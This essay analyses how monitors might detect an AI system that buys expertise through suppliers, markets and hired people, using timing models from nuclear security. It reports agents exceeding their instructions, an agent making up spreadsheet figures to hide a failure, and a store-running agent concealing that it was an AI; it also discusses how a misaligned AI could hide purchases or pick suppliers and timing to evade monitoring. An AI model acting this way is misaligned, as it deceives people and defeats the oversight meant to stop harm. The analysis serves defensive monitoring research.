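# Detecting an AI system that buys expertise: market delays, transaction records and human contacts

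## Why an AI system might buy expertise, and what that exposes

An AI system buys expertise when it pays people or firms for skilled work, advice or results that it cannot produce itself. It might commission a laboratory test, pay a consultant for an afternoon or order a piece of engineering. Bulk purchases of chips, energy or land are a separate subject. Work that a system does internally can stay on one company's computers. Buying expertise matters to AI safety because it involves outsiders, such as suppliers, banks and couriers, and one of them might notice that something is wrong in time to stop it.

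### A plan that runs on mail order

In an early thought experiment, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks far faster than people but can act on the physical world only through them ("Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008). The AI designs proteins that would assemble into a crude molecular machine, then emails the designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of which boasted of 72-hour turnaround. It finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them as instructed. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole sequence would take about a week. He acknowledged that he had made up the scenario and that a better planner might find a better route.

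Yudkowsky used the week's delay to show how little protection a slow world offers. Some people held that a fast mind is no great threat because it can affect the world only as quickly as human hands move. He answered that such a mind would put all its effort into finding the shortest way to stop depending on human hands. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it would have some 19,500 years of thought in a single week.

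Someone trying to stop the plan could make use of that week's delays, records and human contacts. An AI with its own laboratory could skip most of the week, but this one has to wait for the supplier, then the courier, then the helper. The laboratory has an order on file and presumably a payment, the courier has a delivery address, and the helper has instructions from a stranger. Laboratory staff have processed the order, and one person has done something odd with a beaker. The plan needs all of these people to go along with it, but Yudkowsky does not ask whether any of them might hesitate.

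Three terms describe what the plan exposes. *Market latency* is the time from deciding to buy a service to having a usable result. If the AI orders a vial, that time includes the mixing someone must do after delivery. The *transaction trail* is the records a purchase leaves with platforms, suppliers, banks, carriers and authorities. A *human touchpoint* is a moment in a purchase when a person sees enough to question, refuse or report it.

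That last definition is stricter than a count of the people involved. A driver who carries a sealed box has handled the purchase but has seen nothing to object to. The helper is harder to classify, because someone who believes a good cover story sees the vials and the instructions without knowing what they are for. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on this kind of deception, so it may have no touchpoint even though it involves several people.

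He also expected obstacles, and wrote, "If one path is blocked, you choose another". One careful supplier may therefore not be enough, because a refused buyer may take the order elsewhere. Still, the buyer then has to wait again, and new people see the request. How much that helps depends on whether anyone connects the refused order with the next one.

### Making or buying

The question of why a capable AI would buy expertise resembles one economists have long asked about companies. As *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) recounts, Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets can coordinate economic activity through prices. He answered that firms arise where organising work internally costs less than arranging it through the market. Oliver Williamson later named three factors that affect this choice: how specialised the investment is to one deal, how hard the contract is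 to specify and monitor, and how often the need comes up. Markets work well for standardised goods, such as routine laboratory tests, but less well for open-ended research problems.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies this reasoning to software. In its framework, an AI agent (a system that pursues a task with little supervision) can do a job itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use another agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. These options differ in expected cost and in how confident the agent can be of the result. The framework also covers AI systems that delegate to people. A system that lacks a skill the job requires can't do the job itself unless it can learn the skill without too much time or expense, so it may buy expertise even when buying is slow and expensive.

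This gap in knowledge causes a further problem after delivery. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily the delegator can verify the outcome. A formal proof or a piece of code can be checked automatically, so the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted supplier or expensive oversight. A buyer that knows little about the field would struggle to provide that oversight, and may have to pay a second expert to judge the first one's work. That would add delay, records and another person who understands the subject. The ignorance that leads to a purchase can therefore also make it easier to notice, though probably not when it is obvious whether the product works.

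An AI system capable of planning all this may still have technical gaps that matter. Some are physical, as when an AI knows exactly how a procedure goes but has nobody to carry it out. Developers can create others deliberately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models whose weights anyone can download, removed material related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models kept their general knowledge but scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the filtered subject. The result was less clear on multiple-choice questions, where filtering suppressed knowledge of the subject compared with the unfiltered baseline, but less effectively than a rival technique called circuit breaking.

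Developers are still pursuing the approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends it to models of proteins. The study measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability through further training, using models of several sizes trained on data with different levels of filtering. It also describes a related method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of a model. The developer can remove that part before release, which can produce one version with the capability for trusted users and another without it.

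A filtered model that can still plan, write emails and pay bills is quite close to the buyer Yudkowsky imagined. Filtering makes the knowledge hard to restore inside the model, but it doesn't stop the model from buying results from a supplier who has that knowledge. If developers come to rely on deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge as a safeguard, they also have a reason to care about who is monitoring the market.

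The balance between making and buying is shifting. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, while also creating new frictions such as congestion. In Coase's terms, lower transaction costs favour buying. Buying also can't be assumed to be slow, because an agent may search and negotiate very quickly, though this doesn't speed up the supplier's own work or the shipping.

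Software can now hire people directly. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, AI agents can search for workers, post tasks and pay for the work. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the agent accepts proof that the work was done (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*). By early December RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but in March Tani had put the number of completed jobs at only about 5,500. A reporter who tried the site found human founders micromanaging some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

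Most of the jobs are errands such as deliveries, photographs or attendance at a meeting, so the site is better evidence that AI systems can hire people through it than that they use it to buy skilled work. They would not need a special site to buy skilled work. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a user's login and card details can message, brief and pay people on general freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, where clients go to find specialists.

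### Who is behind the order

An *AI-directed purchase* is one in which an AI system chooses what to buy and from whom, whether or not a person authorised it. The definition is broad because a supplier often cannot tell from an order whether anyone authorised it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks partly by which actor, if any, intends harm. Three cases that may come up in monitoring can be separated in the same way.

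The AI may be pursuing aims of its own, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, meaning that the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. No one with authority over the system wants the purchase, so the developer and the account's owner would both side with anyone trying to stop it if they found out. A capable system in this position therefore has a reason to hide the purchase from them.

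In another case, a person sets a legitimate task and the AI goes beyond it. Small incidents of this kind have already happened. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for Amazon cloud services he had never requested, and he was not sure what else it had touched. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a shopping agent put 72 eggs that were not on an investor's list in his cart, which he then checked out himself. When asked why, the agent could find no note explaining the choice.

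Neither purchase was dangerous, and neither provided much expertise. But they show that an AI can start a purchase nobody asked for even when it isn't scheming, and the eggs show that a person's approval at the checkout may not catch it. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake if the system did not know that harm would follow, and misalignment if it did. Krook considers a more serious case, in which an agent with a lawful objective goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime, possibly through people it has hired. Here too the owner has reason to help the monitor, and the agent may not be hiding anything. The more likely problem is noticing the purchase in time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, creates records of what each party to a transaction was shown. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026),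 these records can help when somebody disputes a payment, but not when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

The remaining case is a person who uses an AI to buy help for a harmful purpose, which Shah and colleagues call misuse. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* gives the example of someone who wants to learn another person's daily movements and leaves the hiring to an agent. The agent divides the job into harmless-looking errands, so no single worker sees the overall purpose. This is the best-documented case so far, since *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that harmful human operators were the only type of adversary directly observed in its sample of RentAHuman listings.

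Asking the account holder whether they approved a purchase is a good way to check whether the AI acted without permission. In cases of misuse, though, the account holder has the harmful purpose and will say yes, so a monitor has to judge what was ordered or the pattern of orders. Krook adds that the law may leave nobody clearly responsible, because hired workers may not know they are taking part in a crime, and so may lack criminal intent, while the AI has no legal personhood. He proposes making both users and workers liable for some of these crimes, including strict liability (liability without proof of intent) where the risk is common knowledge. Such a rule might give workers a reason to ask more questions.

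The cases can also overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own model weights out of the developer's control. A supplier is unlikely to work out the motives behind such a case from an order form, but it can judge whether the order itself is acceptable and leave the motives to someone with more information.

### What has to be true for monitoring to work

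The hope of catching such purchases rests on three claims about buying, and on a further claim about what they make possible.

1. Buying a skill is slower than using one the system already has.
2. Buying leaves more records.
3. Buying involves more people who could question, refuse or report what is going on.
4. The extra time, records and people give someone a real opportunity to intervene.

The claim about intervention does not follow from the others. A purchase can take a month without anyone looking at it, its records can sit with five organisations that never compare them, and a dozen people can each handle a piece of the work that looks ordinary. The delay helps only if somebody notices the purchase and stops it before the effort is complete. The claims need not all hold in every case. A knowledgeable supplier can stop a fast purchase by refusing it on sight, and an investigator can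 stop a slow one after reconstructing it from bank records.

An AI system's work can also leave records when it buys nothing. A developer that runs an AI on its own servers can log what the system does, and Shah and colleagues count monitoring among the main defences against both misuse and misalignment. Those logs may well be more detailed than anything a courier or a bank holds. A purchase adds evidence held by organisations that neither the AI nor its user controls. This matters most when the developer cannot see the system at all, for instance when somebody runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine. The supplier's order records may then be the first place where anyone else could notice what the system is doing.

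## When a warning comes early enough to matter

A supplier who finds an order suspicious still has to tell somebody who can act on it. That person then has to freeze a payment, cancel an order or close an account, and the buyer carries on in the meantime. A *flag* is a signal from a rule, a model or a person that a purchase deserves review. It can stop an acquisition effort only if

*detection delay + response time < intervention window*

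The *detection delay* runs from the suspicious event to the moment someone who can act learns of it. The *response time* runs from that moment to an effective stop. The *intervention window* runs from the suspicious event to the completion of the effort. Suppose a suspicious order is placed on 1 March and the buyer will have everything it needs on 31 March, which gives a window of 30 days. If the bank learns of the order after 12 days and needs another 10 to freeze the account, the effort stops with eight days to spare. If the bank learns of it after 21 days, the freeze comes a day too late, even if the suspicion was well founded.

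Faster detection can't fully make up for a slow response. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, applies the same condition to computer security and illustrates it with invented numbers. Harm occurs at a random time, after 50 seconds on average, and detection takes 10 seconds on average. A remedy that works instantly on detection prevents the harm 83% of the time, but one that takes 30 seconds prevents it only 46% of the time. Even instant detection would raise that figure only to 55%, because the remedy would still take 30 seconds.

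### The critical detection point

Engineers who protect nuclear sites were calculating this kind of race in the 1970s. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method from Sandia Laboratories in the United States for estimating the probability that guards interrupt an intruder in time. It runs on a programmable pocket calculator.

EASI treats the intruder's route as a chain of tasks, such as cutting a fence or crossing a hallway. Each task has an average duration and a spread, and some begin with a sensor. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, gives the full formula, which amounts to

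P(interruption) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) × P(R | Aᵢ) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − P(Aⱼ))

P(Aᵢ) is the probability that sensor *i* detects the intruder and its alarm reaches the guards. P(R | Aᵢ) is the probability that the guards then arrive in time, and the product is the probability that no earlier alarm got through.

In Sasser's worked example, a saboteur gets through a perimeter fence, crosses open ground, breaks through a locked outer door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an inner door. A camera over the open ground has a 30% chance of detecting him, and each door's alarm has a 97% chance. Nine in ten alarms reach the guards, who take four minutes on average to arrive.

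With these figures, at least one alarm gets through about 99% of the time, but the guards interrupt the saboteur only 35% of the time. The camera's alarm leaves them 7.6 minutes, which is plenty, but the camera usually misses the saboteur. The outer door's alarm is far more reliable but leaves 3.6 minutes, so the guards arrive in time only if they are unusually quick or the saboteur is slow. The inner door's alarm leaves six seconds. Cutting the guards' average response time to three minutes raises the chance of interruption to about 88%, while improving the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% raises it to only 75%.

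Delay helps only if it comes after an alarm. The saboteur spends three minutes on the fence and the first stretch of open ground, but no sensor covers either, so that time doesn't improve the chance of stopping him. A barrier that held him in the hallway for about two minutes would raise that chance to nearly 90%. Market delays work the same way. A slow supplier gives a monitor no extra time if the delay comes before any purchase that could raise a flag.

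Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of Sandia training slides, defines the *critical detection point* as the last sensor on a route where a detected intruder still needs more time to finish than the defenders need to respond. Aragon counts the response from the first alarm, including the time needed to assess it, so it corresponds to detection delay plus response time. Snell and Bingham (1989), in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*, find this point by adding up delays backwards from the target until the total exceeds the response time. Only sensors at or before that point count. If the total delay along the route never exceeds the response time, the route has no such point and the probability of interruption is zero, however good the sensors are.

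### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, has to decide how often to inspect. Under the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the agency's deadlines for detecting a diversion should roughly match the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and assembled the other components.

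| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The match is poor in the top row, where the goal is at least three times the conversion time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called this puzzling. He thought a conversion time of 7–10 days was realistic, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. His larger objection was that the goals cover only the delay before detection and allow no time for a response. Even detection within the conversion time, he argued, would leave no time for diplomatic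 pressure, or for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Cochran also pointed out that the numbers began in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied.

The goals are easier to defend if detection is partly meant to deter. A state that expects inspectors to find out may never start, even if they would find out too late to stop it. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a broad range of opinion on how timely safeguards need to be. A late flag on a purchase might similarly deter a person who fears prosecution for misusing an AI system. It is harder to say whether it would deter an AI system with its own aims.

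The 2022 edition comes closer to the timing condition. In it, the IAEA defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon, for instance from the diversion to the end of the path. This is nearly the same as an intervention window. The edition keeps the conversion times but no longer lists the three fixed goals among its safeguards concepts. It also describes approaches tailored to each state.

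Any such deadline assumes that inspectors can get in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that in November Iran was still keeping them out of every nuclear facility that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. In September 2026, more than a year after the bombing, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Monitors of purchases also depend on access, since they can't flag an order that the supplier never shows them.

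### Five purchases in a row

EASI's formula becomes simpler if every duration is fixed. The response to a given flag then either always arrives in time or never does, and

P(timely stop) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each *p* is the chance that a purchase raises a flag. The product includes only the purchases flagged early enough, up to the critical detection point *k*.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system needs five services, each of which depends on the result of the one before. They take 3, 10, 7, 14 and 5 days, so the effort lasts 39 days. Each order has a 10% chance of raising a flag when placed, and detection and response together take 20 days.

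| Purchase | Market latency (days) | Ordered on day | Intervention window (days) | Window if every latency halves (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 39 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 34 | 5 | 2.5 |

Only the first three orders leave more than 20 days. The chance of a timely stop is therefore 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Counting all five orders gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which is the chance of a flag at any point, including one that comes too late.

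If the market becomes twice as fast, the whole effort takes 19.5 days and the chance of a timely warning falls to zero. Suppliers raise just as many flags as before, but detection and response take 20 days, so nobody can act on any of them in time. If detection and response took 5 days instead, a flag on any of the first four orders would come early enough, and the chance would be 34% at either market speed. A flag on the last order would still come too late, because even in the slower market it leaves exactly five days, all of which detection and response would use.

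If the services don't depend on each other, the system can place all five orders on day one. The effort then ends after 14 days, when the slowest service delivers. A 20-day response is always too late, but a 5-day response is in time whichever of the five orders is flagged.

| How the system buys | 20-day detection and response | 5-day detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 27% | 34% |
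| One after another, in half the time | 0% | 34% |
| All at once | 0% | 41% |

A faster buyer can therefore be easier to stop. If the response is quick enough, the monitor has its best chance when the buyer buys everything at once, because every order is then placed while there is still time to act.

The sharp drop to zero is partly an effect of using fixed durations, since in the faster market the first order comes only half a day too late. If the 20 days are instead an average with a standard deviation of four days, the full EASI formula still gives a steep fall, from about 29% in the slower market (rather than 27%) to about 8% in the faster one (rather than zero).

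The timing of the flag within a purchase also matters. If suspicion arises only on delivery, the windows in the slower market shrink to 36, 26, 19, 5 and 0 days. Only two purchases then leave enough time for a 20-day response, and the chance of a timely warning drops to 19%. Better screening helps only when there is enough time to respond. With a 20-day response, making a flag certain on the fourth and fifth orders would change nothing, but raising the chance on the first order from 10% to 50% would lift the total to about 60%. Screening that strict would probably also cause more false alarms.

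### What the formula takes for granted

Multiplying the chances treats the flags as independent, and they probably are not. One convincing cover story might keep every order from being flagged, or one odd detail about the account might get them all flagged. If each of three flags has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one ranges from 10%, if they always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do. The 27% in the example is near the top of that range, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

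*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that the formula still holds without independence if each *p* means the chance of a flag given that all the earlier orders passed. Those chances may well fall with each order, because a buyer who has passed two checks is more likely to be placing orders that look ordinary. Suppose half of all such efforts have a 20% chance of a flag on every order and the other half have none. The average chance per order is still 10%, but the chance of a flag on at least one of three orders is 24%, and further purchases could never raise it above 50%. If a supplier or platform checked a customer more closely after a doubtful order, the later chances would rise instead.

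The formula also takes the list of purchases as given, while a capable buyer may choose its suppliers and timing to evade the monitor. EASI has the same limitation, and Sasser says an analyst can't use it to decide which route to examine. To address this, Snell and Bingham wrote software to find the routes with the lowest chance of interruption. At one test site, it found the ten weakest of about 6.7 million combinations of route and tactic in roughly four minutes. The average vigilance of suppliers is likewise a poor guide to the chance of detection, because the buyer needs only one careless supplier for each service. But the software starts from a diagram of every door and fence, and a monitor of skilled services is unlikely to have anything as complete.

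Repeated dealings may weaken a check further. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a defence that an attacker has bypassed stays open to that attacker until somebody discovers them. Similarly, a supplier who has accepted a customer once might ask fewer questions the next time. The model also allows for many attackers, who must each get past the defences separately, and it counts even one success as a failure of the defence. If three unrelated buyers each had the 27% chance of being stopped from the example, the chance of stopping all three would be only 2%.

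Perhaps the weakest assumption is that a timely flag stops the whole effort. With a 20-day response, no flagged order in the example can be cancelled before delivery, because the slowest takes 14 days to arrive. A flag on the second order, placed on day 3, leads to action on day 23. The service arrived on day 13, and the system is already waiting for its fourth purchase. Acting then helps only if someone has connected the flagged order to the account, the other suppliers or the AI system itself. If investigators manage that half the time, the 27% falls to 14%. A 5-day response could stop the second, third or fourth order before delivery, though the buyer might place it again elsewhere.

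The IAEA faces a similar problem when a state removes material in many small amounts. It can add those amounts up and compare the total with 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Skilled services don't add up in the same way. Someone looking at a single flagged order may not know what else the buyer needs, and so has to guess how long the intervention window is.

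## How long buying takes compared with doing the work

The services in the worked example took between 3 and 14 days each, but those figures are hypothetical. In a real purchase, much of the delay comes from arranging the work rather than doing it. A buyer might spend two weeks finding a specialist, signing a contract and waiting for a free slot, and then get an answer in an afternoon.

### Why a purchase has so many steps

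Market latency has seven stages. The buyer finds a supplier, agrees terms, passes any identity and credit checks, and waits until the supplier has capacity. The supplier then does the work and delivers the result, and the buyer checks it. A report whose figures the buyer can't interpret doesn't count as a usable result yet.

Most of these stages shrink or disappear when the work stays inside one organisation. Ronald Coase's 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm* gives the example of a workman who changes departments because somebody orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. Nobody has to advertise the job or compare bids, as an outside buyer may have to. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), Coase's examples of the cost of using the market include finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each transaction. Firms also use contracts,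 but these last longer, so firms negotiate less often. Coase was writing about costs, but searching and negotiating also take time, and they make up the first two stages here.

Like the firm in Coase's theory, an AI system that does its own work can assign tasks without going through a market. It can pass a task to another copy of itself without advertising a job, signing a contract or waiting for the copy to finish work for another customer.

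Strangers can't rely on each other, so before and after the work the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the payment will arrive, and the buyer checks whether the work is sound. Oliver Williamson's three factors help explain why some purchases take much longer than others. A supplier that has to buy equipment only one customer needs will want protection before it starts, in case that customer later backs out or demands a lower price. If the work is hard to specify, writing the contract and checking the result both take longer. Frequent dealing saves time because a regular customer already has an account, agreed terms and a payment history. An AI system filling a one-off gap in its abilities would have none of these and would go through every stage for a single result.

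A routine laboratory test should be one of the quicker purchases, because the supplier has already fixed the price, terms and format. In a consulting project, the client and consultant first have to agree on the question. Contract research is even harder to schedule, since nobody may know how long the work will take until someone has tried it. Suppliers' advertised times can understate the total time a purchase takes. The 72-hour turnaround in Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, presumably starts once the laboratory has accepted the order, and leaves out whatever the customer had to do before then.

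### Andon Market

One of the more detailed cases of an AI system going through these stages comes from Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run. The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

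According to Andon Labs' blog post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Luna had job listings live within five minutes of its deployment. In that time it also made profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, wrote the job description and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to verify the business.

NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that the job posting drew over 100 applications and that Luna, the AI running the store, interviewed around 20 people and hired two. The number of interviews comes from the Andon Labs team. The number of applications comes from Luna's own emails and may not be reliable, since Luna also told NBC that its responsibilities included signing the lease, which a person had signed.

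The interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web, and the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes made an offer after about three minutes. RetailWire reports that Luna did most of the talking and offered jobs to about half the people it interviewed. Twenty calls of 15 minutes would take five hours, so the rest of the time between listing and hire must have gone on things such as waiting for people to apply, finding times to talk and letting candidates decide.

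Luna kept its camera off and did not say that it was an AI unless someone asked. It told an Andon Labs employee that mentioning this in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That choice may have saved time by keeping more applicants, but NBC found that it also made several of them wary and left one confused about why the interviewer would not show its face.

NBC gives the shop's opening date, 10 April 2026, but not the date of the listing, so it is unclear how long hiring took. A rough estimate is possible for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages. One barista said he first thought the job advert was a joke because it had appeared on 1 April, according to the Oman Observer. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with the AI. Business Today (2026) reports that the café started on 18 April. If he had been hired by then, the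 process took at most 17 days from the advert.

Neither case involves buying rare expertise. Shop assistants and baristas are easier to find than specialists, but a permanent job may take longer to settle than a single commission because it is a bigger commitment. The figures are most useful for showing how little of the total time the software's own work took.

### What people had to do for Luna

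The five-minute listing depended on work that people had already done. Luna could verify the business only because a company with articles of incorporation existed. Andon Labs staff had opened Luna's bank and email accounts and continued to approve significant purchases. The lease needed a handwritten signature and a notary. Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. An AI system with no company behind it would have to obtain all of this some other way, or find suppliers who don't ask for it, before it could post a listing that quickly.

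Luna's search for painters is closer to buying a skilled service. It first tried to hire one in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a country menu on the job platform Taskrabbit. For the mural, it looked up painters in San Francisco and sent inquiries to several local businesses on Yelp, with pictures of the design attached. The artist it chose told NBC that they didn't know at first that they were dealing with an AI, and that the job felt "a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna. They still finished the mural. The design was a smiling moon, and The Next Web notes that its face differed slightly in every version, on the wall and on the merchandise. Luna had been unable to reproduce its own logo, so it probably had difficulty judging whether the painter had got it right.

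Some deliveries need a person to be there. Luna ordered an internet connection for the shop and booked the installation for eight o'clock on a Sunday morning, then asked Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, if she could be there to set up the router. Suppliers also set deadlines. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the agent in Stockholm sometimes misses the bakeries' daily order deadlines. A missed deadline may well delay an order by a day, however fast the agent can write it.

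According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, Luna asks what it calls the Board when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy. Its purchases may then wait for a person on the buyer's side as well as the supplier's.

Software can be slow even at jobs that need no physical presence. One of the shop's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. A buyer that overlooked a contractor's missed deadlines in the same way would wait weeks longer for the work.

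Luna was slow as a seller too. Two customers, John Torous and Jill Noorily of Beth Israel Deaconess, visited the shop in June and tried to buy something, but Luna was offline and the shop employee had no authority to take payment. They then spent about two weeks emailing Luna and dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions before they received two broken mugs.

### How fast the AI would have been

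In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 people from Upwork, three for each task, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Four AI agent set-ups, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus, attempted the same tasks. On tasks where both people and agents succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time.

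This comparison covers only working time, so it leaves out most of a buyer's wait. Before any recording began, the researchers had to find people with suitable education and current professional experience, and screen them by their portfolios and client ratings. The jobs were also small, with an average price of $24.79, so finding and briefing the right person could easily take longer than the work.

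The agents also had success rates 32.5–49.5% lower than people's, and they sometimes hid failures. One agent couldn't read figures from scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. These were 2025 systems, and later ones are more capable, so the gap in success rates is probably smaller now.

A more basic problem with using the 88.3% figure to compare buying with doing is that it comes from tasks that the agents could complete. An AI system has little reason to buy help with those, and its working speed is irrelevant to tasks that it can't do at all.

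The study also offers some evidence about the checking stage, because some of the human workers used AI tools. Those who used AI for a particular step worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to time spent checking and correcting the AI's output, and partly to the lower expertise of the people who delegated everything. An AI system that buys a finished result in a field it doesn't know is in a similar position, because it also has to check the work without much expertise.

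### Which stages software can shorten

Neither the Andon Labs experiments nor Wang and colleagues' study measures how long it takes to buy specialist work from start to finish, but a hypothetical case can show how much a fast buyer gains. Suppose an AI system wants an analysis that takes a specialist three days, on a sample that a courier has to return.

| Stage | Ordinary buyer (days) | Fast AI buyer (days) | What holds the AI buyer back |
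|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | 3 | 0.5 | Suppliers take time to reply |
| Agreeing terms | 2 | 1 | Someone at the supplier reads the contract |
| Identity and credit checks | 2 | 2 | The supplier or bank sets the pace |
| Waiting for capacity | 5 | 5 | The specialist has other customers |
| The work | 3 | 3 | The specialist's own speed |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 | The courier |
| Checking the result | 2 | 0.5 | How well the buyer understands it |
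| Total | 18 | 13 | |

The AI buyer saves five days by speeding up three stages. Making it even faster would save almost no more time, because the remaining stages depend on other people and take 11 days.

The half-day for checking assumes the system can test the result automatically. If it needs a second expert to judge the first one's work, it may have to repeat most of the steps in the table, and the total time could nearly double.

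The slower stages could also get shorter if suppliers change how they work. A freelancer who gained as much from AI as the faster group in Wang and colleagues' study would cut the three days of work by less than a day. A supplier that sells an automated service, with fixed prices and instant sign-up, would save far more time. The whole purchase, from finding the supplier to receiving the result, might then take minutes, with no queue. An AI system might still need such a service because the supplier has a specialised model or data that nobody else has. For purchases of that kind, the claim that buying is slow may be false.

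This currently seems more likely for computer work than for laboratory work, where someone or something has to handle the sample. Few jobs on RentAHuman have been completed, which suggests that having many potential workers does not guarantee speed.

### When buying is the faster route

Using a skill the system already has will nearly always be quicker than buying it. Three days of specialist work is about 24 working hours. If the agents' speed advantage in Wang and colleagues' study carried over to this task, an AI system could do the work in under three hours, while the purchase in the table takes 13 days.

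The AI system would not even need to be good at it. If each attempt takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time to a success is

*t / p*

If *t* is 2.8 hours, a system that succeeds half the time needs 5.6 hours on average. One that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 12 days, which is slightly less time than buying takes.

That calculation rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that attempts are independent, but a system that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail for the same reason each time. The second is that the system can recognise a success. The agent that made up figures for the scanned bills could have tried a hundred times and still had no way of knowing which spreadsheet was right.

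If the success rate is zero, the system has to learn before it can start. The comparison is then between

*learning time + working time + checking time*

and the whole market latency. In the example, buying is faster whenever learning takes more than about 13 days. Learning might take only hours if the missing knowledge is in a manual that the system can read. It could take months if it depends on experiments, and the system may have to pay a laboratory to run those anyway. A model whose developer filtered a subject out of its training data might need further training, for which somebody has to find the data and the computing power. In that case a consultant who takes three weeks could be the quickest route available.

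An AI system that could do the work itself would usually not buy it, so the purchases a monitor sees will tend to be those where buying was faster or the only option. Comparing the time taken by buying and by in-house work is therefore of limited use to a monitor. The chance of stopping a purchase depends mainly on how many days it takes, which can be a month even when buying is the fastest option.

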